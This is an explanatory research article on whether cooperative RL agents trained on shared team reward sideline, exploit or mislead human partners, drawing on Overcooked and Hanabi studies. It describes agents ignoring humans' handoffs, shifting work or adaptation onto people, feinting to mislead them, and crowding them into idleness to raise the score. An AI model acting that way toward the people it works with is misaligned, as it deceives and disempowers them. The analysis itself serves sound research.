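# Do agents trained on team reward learn to exploit or sideline human partners?

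## What is team reward, and what could go wrong for a human partner?

Team reward is a single score that every member of a team receives in full, regardless of who did the work. Researchers use it to train artificial agents for cooperative tasks. For example, two programs might play a cooking game in which both get 20 points whenever either one serves a soup. Over millions of steps, each program shifts towards behaviour that earns more points. Many of these agents later work with a partner they never trained with, often a person. The score counts only the soups served, not how much of the walking the person did or whether anything they did made a difference, so an agent can score very well and still be a poor partner.

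The training method is reinforcement learning, which is systematic trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Nobody labels the right action. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so that actions which led to more reward over the whole run of play become more likely. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find better ones, but it may lose reward while it tries (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). For example, an agent that gives up early on passing onions to its partner will never learn how much reward passing could have earned.

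### A game with one payoff

The standard model for two learners is the two-player Markov game. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player, $A_1$ and $A_2$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function for each player. In a kitchen, a state specifies where both cooks stand, what they hold, and what is in each pot. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the two players' actions. If both players have the same reward function, $R_1 = R_2 = R$, the game has a common payoff. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, described such games, for any number of players, as multiagent Markov decision processes.

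In the version of this game that Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) use in *Who is Helping Whom?*, both players maximise the same expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two policies, $r_t$ is the reward that both players receive at timestep $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 20-point soup delivered at step 100 counts for about 7.3 points at the start of the game, and the same soup at step 200 for about 2.7. Delay therefore reduces how much a delivery counts, and people are often slower than programs. A *best response* to a given partner is the policy $\pi_1$ that maximizes $J$ while $\pi_2$ stays fixed.

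The model also assumes that the human wants the points. A person might instead want to practise plating soups, or just to have something to do, and $R$ does not include those aims.

Sharing the score also makes learning harder. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of three robots that all try to pick up the same apple. Two of them are strong enough to lift it together and the third contributes nothing, but all three receive +1, so training reinforces the useless attempt along with the useful ones. This is called the multi-agent credit assignment problem. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), most of the literature addresses it by estimating each agent's contribution, yet training on the team reward alone has matched those methods on the same StarCraft benchmarks. Some teams of language models are now also trained this way. The method in *s$^3$* (2026), for example, gives every message, move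 and stretch of private reasoning the same credit.

### Who the agent trains with

An agent needs a partner during training, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself. In this setup, called *self-play*, the algorithm adjusts both policies together, searching for the pair with the highest $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$.

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, where one side's loss is the other's gain. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to show why that success may not carry over to cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points; the human blunders and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the agent plans for a perfect partner and picks the branch that leads to 8 points; the human blunders and both get 1.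 Wrongly assuming that the human will play well is therefore harmless when the human is an opponent, but can lead to the worst possible result when the human is a teammate.

Two competent partners can still fail to coordinate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a point only if they choose the same one. If the levers are identical, the best they can expect is 0.1. If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, two sensible strangers should both choose it because it is the only one that stands out, and choosing at random among the other nine would earn them only 0.11 on average. In self-play, however, an agent trains with a copy of itself, and the two settle on one of the nine full-value levers and score a perfect 1.0. The agent then scores nothing with an independently trained partner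 that settled on a different lever.

The favourite lever is a *convention*, an arbitrary habit that works only because both sides share it. Real examples are stranger. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the card game Hanabi that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, a meaning no person would guess.

*Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a partner the agent never met in training, without practicing together first. Hu and colleagues used the term for a fairly narrow case, in which separate designers agree on a learning method but cannot agree on anything else. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, keep the term for that case and use "ad-hoc teamplay" when the partner may come from anywhere. Research with human partners mostly uses the broad sense of zero-shot coordination,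 because a human partner does not come from the agent's training run.

One way to prepare an agent to work with people is to train it with a program that imitates them, called a human model. Researchers can build one by *behaviour cloning*, which means recording people playing and fitting a program to predict the action a person took in each game state. Carroll and colleagues built theirs from roughly 16 recorded games per kitchen. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the team added a rule that forces a random action after three steps in the same position. For Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues trained a clone on 101,096 two-player games, then improved it using reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the human style.

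Researchers use such models for testing as well as for training. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes that the field increasingly substitutes clones for human participants, whose time costs money. But people change how they play within a single game once they see what their partner is like, and Carroll and colleagues' clones did not. A test with a partner that never adapts cannot reveal whether an agent relies on its partner to adapt.

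The other common approach is to train with a *partner population*. Researchers usually first use self-play to produce a varied set of partners, then train a new agent with partners drawn from that set. The training signal is still mainly the team reward, but the agent has to cope with a wider range of habits.

### Two games, a kitchen and a deck of cards

Most of the experiments with human partners take place in Overcooked-AI, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, tip it onto a dish and carry it to the serving counter, and both players receive 20 points. Each player has six actions: four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. A standard game lasts 400 timesteps. Both players can see everything. (During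 training the agents also got small extra rewards for steps such as putting an onion in a pot, which the researchers reduced to zero as training went on.)

Researchers still use the five original kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests on all five, with the same 20 points per soup. Two of the kitchens are most relevant to how an agent treats its partner.

In *Forced Coordination*, a counter separates the cooks, and neither can complete a soup unless one passes ingredients across to the other. Biswas and colleagues call this required cooperation. An agent that ignores its partner earns nothing, so a good score is decent evidence that the two are working together.

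*Counter Circuit* is a loop around a long central counter. A cook can carry each onion round the loop to the pots, or the two cooks can pass onions straight across the counter, which is quicker if both take part. But one cook can also make and serve every soup while the other stands idle. Because cooperation is optional, the score is much weaker evidence of whether the cooks cooperated.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order, for at most 25 points. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand and uses up one of eight shared tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. The team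 loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card, and it scores zero if it loses all three.

Hanabi is hard because hints are scarce. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to fully identify all 25 cards it wants to play. Players therefore infer more from a hint than it literally states. For example, if a teammate's hint singles out one card, that card is probably worth playing. This works only if both players make the same inference, and a partner with different conventions will make the wrong one.

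### Four things that can go wrong

*Sidelining* means earning team reward in a way that makes the human's actions matter little. Suppose a person in Counter Circuit leaves onions on the central counter for the agent, but the agent fetches its own from the dispenser. Both players are rewarded for the soups they deliver, but the score would have been about the same if the person had done nothing.

An agent can also *exploit* its human partner, which means earning team reward by shifting work, or the burden of adapting, onto the human. For example, an agent shifts work when it stands beside the pot while the person fetches all three onions. Carroll and colleagues saw agents shift the burden of adapting in a ring-shaped kitchen, where some would travel in only one direction and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. Once the person learns to go the other way round, the score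 recovers. Biswas and colleagues warn that when people make up for an idle or inflexible agent, the team's good result hides the agent's fault.

*Misleading* is acting in a way that leads the human to believe something false, whether or not the agent represents that belief. In a kitchen where both players see everything, the false belief will usually be about what the agent is going to do next. For example, the agent might head towards the onions. The person assumes the agent will handle them and goes to fetch a dish, but the agent turns round and does something else. If the team needed that dish, the detour increased the team's reward, and training will make the agent more likely to repeat it.

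*Over-accommodation* is the opposite failure, in which the agent follows the human so closely that the task, or the human's own aim, suffers. For example, an agent carrying a finished soup down a narrow passage might back out whenever the person steps towards it, even though the person is only trying to get out of its way, so the soup is never delivered. Making the agent more responsive to its partner, an obvious cure for sidelining, could cause this failure.

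Here "exploit" and "mislead" describe an agent's behaviour and its effects, without implying the motive they suggest in ordinary speech. An agent that always circles clockwise may do so only because the copy of itself it trained with did. To decide whether the words apply, we need to know who did the walking, whether the result would have changed if the person had acted differently, what the person believed, and how many soups the team delivered. All of this can be measured, at least in principle, without assuming anything about what goes on inside the agent.

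### Is it the reward or the learning?

When an agent behaves in one of these ways, does the reward favour the behaviour, or did learning fail to find something better?

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that in 400 timesteps of Counter Circuit an agent working alone can deliver 8 soups, for 160 points. If it passes onions to a partner who catches on, the team delivers 11 soups, for 220 points. If the partner doesn't catch on, onions pile up on the counter and the team delivers only 5, for 100 points. An agent that works alone beside a capable, willing partner therefore forgoes 60 points, which is a failure of training rather than of the reward. Beside a partner who never catches on, working alone is the best response, so the reward favours sidelining. If the agent must choose before it knows which kind of partner it has, passing onions earns more on average only when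 the chance of a willing partner is above one half. An agent trained mostly with partners who never caught on might then sideline a capable human, because working alone was the best response to most of the partners it had met.

Failures of learning are common. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately by self-play in each of the original kitchens, then paired them with one another. In Counter Circuit, the agents averaged 163 points with their own training partners and 59 with strangers, meaning agents they hadn't trained with. The researchers then repeated the training, but started each practice game from a situation that had come up when mismatched agents played together. The agents still practised only with themselves, yet their scores with strangers rose to 140 in Counter Circuit, and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination. This suggests that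 much of the original problem was agents failing in situations they had never seen, such as a dish left on an unusual counter, rather than a clash of conventions. However, the strangers were other programs, and a sizeable gap remained in some kitchens (71 points in the ring-shaped one), so unfamiliar situations may not fully explain what happens with people.

The right remedy depends on why an agent ignores its partner. If it never learned to do better, more varied experience or a better algorithm should help without changing the team reward. But if ignoring the partner earns the most points, a better algorithm will only lead the agent to do so sooner, and the reward itself has to change.

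## Why would a shared reward lead an agent to work around its partner?

For a fixed human partner, training searches for the agent policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \pi_A,\pi_H\right]$$

where $\pi_A$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_H$ is the human's, and $R$ is the total discounted reward from a game. Carroll and colleagues define reward as a function of the state alone, $R: S \to \mathbb{R}$. If the human fetches every onion in one game and stands in a corner in another, but the soups reach the counter at the same timesteps, the two games have equal returns and the objective rates them as equally good.

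Near-ties of this kind occur. Biswas and colleagues paired each of two agents, COLE and HSP, with a copy of itself in Counter Circuit, and both pairs scored 120. The COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies (cases where one cook's action enabled the other's and the result contributed to a soup), while the HSP pair averaged 1.82.

If cooperating and working alone earn the same reward, an agent has no reason to prefer either. Training pushes it towards working alone only if working alone scores higher, or if learning fails to find a cooperative policy that would score higher.

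### When cooperating pays

Take Counter Circuit again, with new invented numbers that make a failed attempt more expensive than before. An agent that works alone delivers 6 soups. If it passes onions across the counter, the team delivers 8 soups when the partner reciprocates and 2 when the partner doesn't. If $p$ is the chance of reciprocation, passing onions yields on average

$$8p+2(1-p)=2+6p$$

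soups, which is more than 6 only when $p>2/3$. The threshold is this high because a failed attempt loses 4 soups and a successful one gains only 2, so successes have to be more than twice as common as failures.

Suppose a third of the agent's training partners act at random, and we count those as never reciprocating. Even if all the others always reciprocate, $p$ is only $2/3$, and always passing onions averages 6 soups, the same as working alone. If the others sometimes fail to reciprocate, it averages less. A fixed cooperative policy therefore can't average more soups than working alone with this mix of partners.

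An agent that could recognise its partner would do better. It would pass onions to the two thirds who reciprocate and work alone beside the rest, for an average of

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 8+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 6\approx 7.3$$

soups, before subtracting the cost of finding out. That cost can be as high as 1.3 soups per game before working alone becomes the better policy. A lone agent making 6 soups in 400 timesteps needs about 89 timesteps to make 1.3 of them, and putting one onion on the counter to see whether anyone picks it up should take far fewer. So the reward favours conditional cooperation here, and an agent that always works alone is leaving points behind.

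Some agents could not carry out the conditional policy even if training favoured it. The network that Carroll and colleagues trained receives only the current state of the kitchen, so it can respond to onions the partner has left on the counter but not to the partner having taken the last three. They suggest networks with memory as one way to handle humans who learn during a game.

### How training misses the better plan

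A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. When all players have the same reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because a change that raised one player's reward would raise everyone's, which is impossible if the joint policy is already the best. However, Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that players can also be in an equilibrium that falls short of the best joint policy by any amount, even when they all have the same reward.

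The proof uses a game with two actions. If both players choose 1 they get $K$, if both choose 0 they get nothing, and if they differ they lose $P$. Two players who both choose 0 are stuck, because if one switches before the other, they lose $P$. But learners that start out exploring should usually avoid getting stuck. Against a partner who picks at random, choosing 1 averages $(K-P)/2$ and choosing 0 averages $-P/2$, so 1 looks better however large the penalty is.

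The climbing game is nastier. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced it to show how learners can settle on the wrong equilibrium. Each player picks one of three actions, and both receive the number in the corresponding cell:

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b | Player 2: c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Player 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
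| **Player 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Player 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both players choose a. But early in training neither player has learned this, and each tries actions more or less at random. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat calculate that if player 1's partner chooses all three actions equally often, player 1 can expect −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. So a looks like the worst of the three actions, even though both players must choose it to get the best result.

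Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, trace the problem to how a learner scores its own actions. In a one-shot game like this one, the value that player 1 learns for an action $a_1$ is

$$Q(a_1)=\sum_{a_2}p(a_2)\,Q(a_1,a_2)$$

where $p(a_2)$ is how often the partner currently chooses $a_2$. The result is an average over everything the partner does, including its mistakes and experiments, so one excellent combination can disappear behind several bad ones. Fulda and Ventura call this *action shadowing*, and expect it especially where failed attempts at coordination bring penalties.

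Matignon and colleagues use the related term *shadowed equilibrium*. A joint choice shadows an equilibrium if a player who deviates alone from the equilibrium can get less than the worst that any player could get by deviating alone from that joint choice. In the climbing game, deviating from (a, a) can give the team a reward of −30, while deviating from (c, c) never gives less than 0. Learners therefore drift towards c. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the climbing game as its standard example of the problem.

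In Claus and Boutilier's runs, the learners then climbed in steps, which gives the game its name. They first settled on (c, c), for 5 points. Player 1 then found that b scored 6 against a partner playing c, player 2 switched to b as well, and they stayed at (b, b), for 7. If player 2 divides its choices between a and b, a is player 1's best choice only when player 2 picks it more than 73% of the time ($30/41$). Neither player has a reason to start choosing a.

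Claus and Boutilier found that learners did little better when they could see what their partner did, as players can in Overcooked. These learners kept a separate value for every pair of actions, so they could record that (a, a) gives a reward of 11. But they still judged each of their own actions by averaging over the partner's replies, weighted by how often the partner had been choosing each one, which produces the same average as before.

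In the kitchen, for example, an agent early in training might put onions on the counter beside a partner that hasn't yet learned to pick them up. The team serves fewer soups, so the agent becomes less likely to pass onions, and the partner has fewer chances to learn what to do with them. Biswas and colleagues suggest that shadowed equilibria explain why trained agents often don't accept a partner's offers to cooperate when one cook can do the whole job.

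The best evidence that this is a failure of learning is that researchers can change the outcome without changing the payoffs, which punish failed attempts. In Matignon and colleagues' tests of the climbing game, ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for each action from experience, found the best joint choice in 16% of 500 trials. Two optimistic versions found it in every trial. One keeps the best result each action has produced and ignores worse ones, assuming that bad results came from the partner's experimenting. The other, hysteretic Q-learning, raises its estimates quickly after good results and lowers them slowly after bad ones.

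Even the timing of exploration can determine whether agents settle on a good joint choice. Matignon and colleagues also used a game in which two joint choices earn 10 points and a safe one earns 2, but the agents lose 100 if each aims for a different one of the two best choices. When they kept the algorithm and rewards fixed and changed only how quickly random exploration faded, the share of runs that ended on one of the best choices ranged from 0% to 96.6%.

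The problem also appears in multi-step games. In a game by Boutilier, the first player can take a safe route worth 7, or a route on which both players must then choose matching actions. With no penalty for a mismatch, ordinary Q-learning always settled on the better, joint route. With a penalty of 100, it took the safe route in 94% of trials. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in a two-agent grid world, where learners that maximised average reward tended to gather at an inferior spot because a partner's deviations did less damage there.

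However, optimism may not solve the problem for an agent that will work with people. When Matignon and colleagues replaced the payoff of 7 with an even chance of 14 or 0, the learner that remembered only its best results found the right answer in just 7% of trials, because it treated a lucky 14 as typical. The hysteretic learner found it in 82%. People are unpredictable too, and an agent that treats every ignored onion as a temporary lapse will keep passing onions to someone who doesn't intend to use them.

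### The lazy agent

In the climbing game, both learners keep playing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe a different failure, in which one agent learns to do the job and the other learns to do almost nothing. Once the first agent is competent, the second agent's experiments get in its way and reduce the team reward, so training discourages the second agent from experimenting and it never becomes useful. They compare this to a two-player football team that counts only total goals. The weaker player's shots usually turn out worse than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

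They saw this in a simple experiment where a single learner controlled both agents. Their proposed solution kept the team reward but split its predicted value into one part per agent:

$$Q\big((h^1,h^2),(a^1,a^2)\big)\approx \tilde Q_1(h^1,a^1)+\tilde Q_2(h^2,a^2)$$

Here $h^i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far, and $a^i$ is its next action. Training fits the sum of the two parts to the team reward, so nobody has to specify how much each agent contributed. Across seven tasks, this method did much better than a single controller or two learners that each used the undivided team reward.

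In a task called Fetch, two agents collect items at one end of a maze and return them to the other, earning the team 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each drop-off. The best plan is to alternate, with one agent collecting while the other returns. On a map with a single narrow corridor, agents with separate networks had the lazy agent problem, in which one agent stays idle. When both agents used the same network, with a label identifying which agent it was controlling, they learned the task perfectly. The team reward was the same in both cases, so it cannot have required one agent to be idle.

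Either agent in such a pair would be a poor partner for a person. The active agent trained with a teammate that contributed nothing, so it had no reason to learn how to use help. The lazy agent will probably leave the work to the human, because its teammate did everything during training. Training a single shared network through self-play removes one source of the problem, but a network that can tell which cook it controls could still learn to work in one position and idle in the other.

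Laziness can also come from the reward, if it penalizes effort. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive the shared reward minus a private penalty. In its simplified kitchen, the team earned 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot, but each agent lost 0.2 points whenever it moved and 2 when it collided. Standard training always produced a pair in which one agent avoided moving and let the other do the work.

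One would expect that from the payoffs. In another of their examples, the team gets 1 point if at least one player works, and each player who works loses 0.4. If its partner is working, an agent gets 1 by idling and 0.6 by joining in. Without that deduction, it gets 1 either way, so it has no incentive to idle or to join in. Qu and colleagues also report policies resembling free-riding in a game of tag where the two chasers had only a shared reward. They inferred this from which pairs of agents scored badly together, which is weaker evidence than a direct measure of effort.

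### When an idle human scores better

Even an agent that learned perfectly would not always cooperate. Suppose the agent can deliver 6 soups alone, but the team delivers only 5 when the human is active, because the human blocks the aisle and leaves dishes on the wrong counter. The optimal policy then earns more with an idle human. If the agent can also get the human to stop working, for example by always reaching the onion dispenser first until the person gives up, doing so increases the shared reward whenever the team gains more soups from the human's idleness than it loses while the agent brings it about.

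Real teammates can make things worse. When Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people to build their human models, they discarded games that scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone. For the Counter Circuit layout, the cut-off was 180 points, or nine soups, in about 1,200 timesteps. Those players may have been confused or inattentive, but an agent that works with the public will meet people like them.

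A shared reward can also make it best to ignore useful information, even when the partner is competent. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two rescuers looking for a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and they cannot talk. They score 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If splitting up loses them 2 points, the best policy is for each to follow the signal, which averages 5.36. If splitting up loses them 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the best policy is to ignore them and always enter the same agreed door, which averages 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, so an agent that disregards what it observes may be responding correctly to the penalty for choosing different doors.

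That price is peculiar to cooperation. Carroll and colleagues' pair of game trees, in which a human blunder gave the agent 7 points instead of 3 in one game and 1 instead of 8 in the other, shows the difference. In both trees the agent moves first and the human replies. Write $u(a,h)$ for the agent's payoff when it chooses $a$ and the human replies with $h$. In a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent plans for the reply that hurts it most:

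$$V_{\text{zero-sum}}=\max_a\min_h u(a,h)$$

Any other reply gives the agent at least this much. In a common-payoff game, the agent that assumes a perfect partner plans for the reply that helps most:

$$V_{\text{common}}=\max_a\max_h u(a,h)$$

If the other player doesn't reply as planned, the agent gets at least its planned score in the first game but at most that score in the second.

An agent that expected mistakes might choose differently. In the cooperative tree, going left gives a reward of 8 or 1, depending on the human's reply. Suppose going right gives 4 (a number invented for this example) whatever the human does. If the human finds the good reply with probability $q$, going left gives $8q+(1-q)=1+7q$ on average, which is more than 4 only when $q>3/7$. When $q<3/7$, the agent does best by going right, which sidelines the human because their move no longer affects the reward. With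 the same rewards, an agent can therefore rely on people too much or too little, depending on how competent it learned to expect its partners to be.

### Telling the causes apart

If an agent works alone because training missed a better policy, pushing it to cooperate with a willing partner should raise the score. The score should fall if the reward favours working alone, and stay about the same if the two policies tie. So if Biswas and colleagues are right that a shadowed equilibrium is hiding a better plan, agents that learn to cooperate should serve more soups, not just share the work of serving the same number.

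Carroll and colleagues built one of the tools for such a test, a "gold-standard" agent trained directly with the simulated human used in the final evaluation so that it could learn that partner's habits. It scored far higher with the simulated human than the self-play agents did, so those agents were missing points they could have earned with this partner. We can't tell from the score alone whether the extra points came from cooperation or from something simpler, such as not getting stuck.

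A fuller experiment would train two agents with the same fixed partner and the same team reward. One would start from a policy that works alone, the other from a scripted policy that passes onions. If the second agent keeps passing onions and scores higher, the first was caught in a learning trap. If the second gradually abandons the partner and its score rises, working alone earns more reward than cooperating with that partner. Researchers could then freeze the partner in a corner to see whether it had been contributing anything. They could also repeat the comparison with partners of different ability, since sidelining caused by the reward should decrease as the partner improves.

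Choosing the partner is the difficult part of the experiment. A model cloned from recorded play does not adapt, so results with it may not hold for a person who adapts early in the game. The experiment needs partners that can learn during the game, or real people with enough time to do so.

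## Do trained agents ignore or replace the people they play with?

A team score can't show whether an agent ignored its partner, so Biswas and colleagues had people play Overcooked with four trained agents and measured how often each agent took the items its human partner had put on a counter. In Counter Circuit, where one cook can do the whole job, the agents left between 70% and 98% of these items untaken. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, the agents left 37% to 41% untaken.

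This is the closest thing to direct evidence that trained agents sideline people. But a person who puts an onion on a counter isn't always offering it to the agent, and ignoring an offer can be reasonable.

### How to count cooperation

Biswas and colleagues translate each moment of a game into a list of true statements, such as "the counter is empty" or "the soup is ready". They take the format from STRIPS, a planning system that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. Each action has preconditions, which are statements that must be true before a player can take it, and each action makes some statements true and others false. In simplified form, passing an onion takes two actions:

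| Action | Must be true first | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human puts the onion down | Human holds onion; counter is empty | Onion is on counter | Human holds onion; counter is empty |
| Agent picks the onion up | Onion is on counter | Agent holds onion; counter is empty | Onion is on counter |

An *interdependence* is a pair of actions by different players, in which whatever the earlier action makes true is a precondition of the later one:

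$$\text{add}(a_j^{t_0})\subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t_0+k}),\qquad i\neq j$$

Player $j$, the giver, acts at time $t_0$, and player $i$, the receiver, acts $k$ timesteps later. The set $\text{add}$ contains the statements an action makes true, and $\text{pre}$ contains the action's preconditions. In the table, the human's action makes "onion is on counter" true, which is a precondition for the agent to pick the onion up, so the two actions form an interdependence.

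Some handoffs achieve nothing. The agent might carry the onion to another counter and leave it there, or the two cooks might pass one onion back and forth all game. Biswas and colleagues therefore call an interdependence constructive only if it meets two more conditions:

- It is *goal-reaching*: the object's final state is part of the goal. For an onion, that means ending up in a soup.
- It is *non-looping*: the giver never gets the object back in the same state, and the receiver never held it in that state before.

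If a person passes an onion and later receives it as part of a finished soup, the exchange is not circular, because the onion has not come back "in the same state."

The measure covers only cooperation that involves an object. It excludes, for example, a cook backing out of a narrow passage to let a partner through, which may save the team several seconds.

### What the agents did with people

The four agents, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), MEP, HSP and COLE, had all trained with varied partner populations. Earlier papers had described such agents as cooperative because their scores were high.

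Biswas and colleagues found that when agents played with human partners, the correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship between the two measures accounts for about 66% of the variation in either one in Forced Coordination, but only 4% in Counter Circuit. Counter Circuit scores alone are therefore almost no help in judging how much the two cooks worked together.

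The study was small. Both 36 and 31 appear as the number of participants, but the two figures are compatible: Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people, of whom five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. If each of those 31 contributed one independent data point, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.18 to 0.51 in Counter Circuit and from about 0.64 to 0.91 in Forced Coordination. The intervals are wide, but they don't overlap, so the difference between the kitchens is probably real. (Several games by the same person are not independent, which makes this a rough check.)

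Another inconsistency is that MEP's interdependence figure is 0.83 in a table and 1.83 in the text, presumably because of a typing error. Both are much smaller than the 10.23 constructive interdependencies that two copies of COLE averaged in Counter Circuit, so the main finding holds either way. But one figure is more than twice the other, so it would be unwise to rank MEP against the other agents until someone has checked the data.

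The participants didn't seem especially bothered, rating the agents' responsiveness slightly above neutral, at 3.33 and 3.31 out of 5. They may not have noticed how many onions the agents ignored, or may not have meant some of those onions as offers.

Biswas and colleagues also replaced the human with a scripted partner that kept initiating cooperation, to see whether the agents would respond. HSP and FCP scored zero with this partner. That score doesn't show that they sidelined it, since an agent that ignored its partner and cooked competently by itself would still have produced soup. HSP and FCP failed at the task altogether, perhaps because the scripted partner led them into situations they had not learned to handle.

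### Was every onion an offer?

Biswas and colleagues treat placing an onion on a counter as the start of a possible handoff, because the other player could pick it up. This rule is easy to apply, since it doesn't require knowing what the person intended. But a cook can hold only one object at a time, so a person who is carrying an onion when a soup finishes cooking may put the onion down to fetch a dish. If the agent leaves the onion there, the rule counts this as a refused handoff, even though the person wasn't offering one.

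Trained agents are much more likely to ignore or replace the people they play with in the Counter Circuit layout than in Forced Coordination. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the two cooks and the pots are on the agent's side, so a person puts an onion on that counter because the agent needs it. In Counter Circuit, a person who does the same thing could be offering the onion to the agent, freeing their hands, or making a mistake.

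How much of the difference could this explain? Suppose an agent in Counter Circuit takes genuine offers as often as the agents took handoffs in Forced Coordination, or about 60% of the time. If a fraction $q$ of the onions on the counter are genuine offers, and the agent takes none of the others, it leaves

$$1-0.6q$$

of them untaken. To get 70%, we need $q=0.5$, so half of the onions would have to be genuine offers. That doesn't seem far-fetched. To get 98%, we need $q\approx0.03$, which means that people put down 97 of every 100 onions for some other reason. Miscounted offers could therefore account for the agent at the bottom of the range, but hardly for the one at the top.

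Games between two people would show how many onions a willing human partner leaves on the counter, but Biswas and colleagues don't report any such games. Their results suggest that even a willing partner would leave some, since the agents left about two in five in Forced Coordination, where the team can't score without handoffs. Some of those onions may have arrived when the pots were already full, or too late in the game to cook.

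A more basic problem is that an agent can ignore its human partner without replacing them. Suppose a human and an agent in Counter Circuit never pass each other anything, and each makes and delivers four soups alone. Their constructive interdependence is zero, but the team would lose half its points if the human stopped working. To establish sidelining, rather than just a lack of handoffs, researchers would have to compare these games with games in which the human does nothing.

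Low interdependence can also be efficient. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with language models in a maze. A model and a person each control a piece, and the team wins when either piece reaches the target. They have ten turns and aim to use as few as possible. On each turn, the model either moves its own piece or gives the move to the person, with or without a suggested direction. The model has reason to involve the person when its own piece starts seven steps from the target and the person's starts five steps away, but not when both start five steps away.

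Three of the four models followed this logic. They moved their own piece on nearly every first turn when the routes were equal or theirs was shorter, and involved the person on 77.5% to 82.5% of first turns when the person's route was shorter. The fourth, Command R, involved the person about 60–65% of the time, largely regardless of who was closer. Counting how often each model involved the human could make Command R look the most cooperative, even though it completed just 22% of the mazes by itself. The only human players were four of the researchers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the public would get on with these models, but the objection to counting involvement doesn't depend on who played.

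Li and colleagues vary how useful the person is and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. The same test in a kitchen would vary how many steps a pass across the counter saves. A good agent should take few handoffs when a pass saves almost nothing, and more as the saving grows. Biswas and colleagues ran a crude version of this test by comparing Counter Circuit, a kitchen where passing is optional, with one where it is necessary. The agents did take more handoffs where the team needed them. The comparison doesn't show whether taking more handoffs in Counter Circuit would have produced more soup. The COLE pair cooperated far more than the HSP pair there but scored no higher.

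### A kitchen where sharing pays

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Munje and colleagues, 2024) removes this doubt with a kitchen layout called Optional Collaboration. Soups can contain onions, tomatoes or both, and mixed soups earn more points. A cook can make single-ingredient soups alone, but to make mixed soups, the cooks have to share ingredients across a central counter, which takes extra time.

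The researchers wrote two simple programs by hand to find out which plan was better. The team scored 306 when both cooks worked individually and 408, a third more, when they shared ingredients. The researchers then trained an agent with the FCP method, and it averaged about 295 over 50 games with the simulated partner from its training.

In this case, cooperating earns about 100 points more, but the agent did not learn to do it. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the partner population is the cause. About a third of the partners in FCP training act completely at random, and an agent that has to make up for them may learn to do everything itself. This is plausible, given how much failed handoffs can lower the score, but it remains a guess because the researchers did not train a second agent without the random partners to see whether it would share the work.

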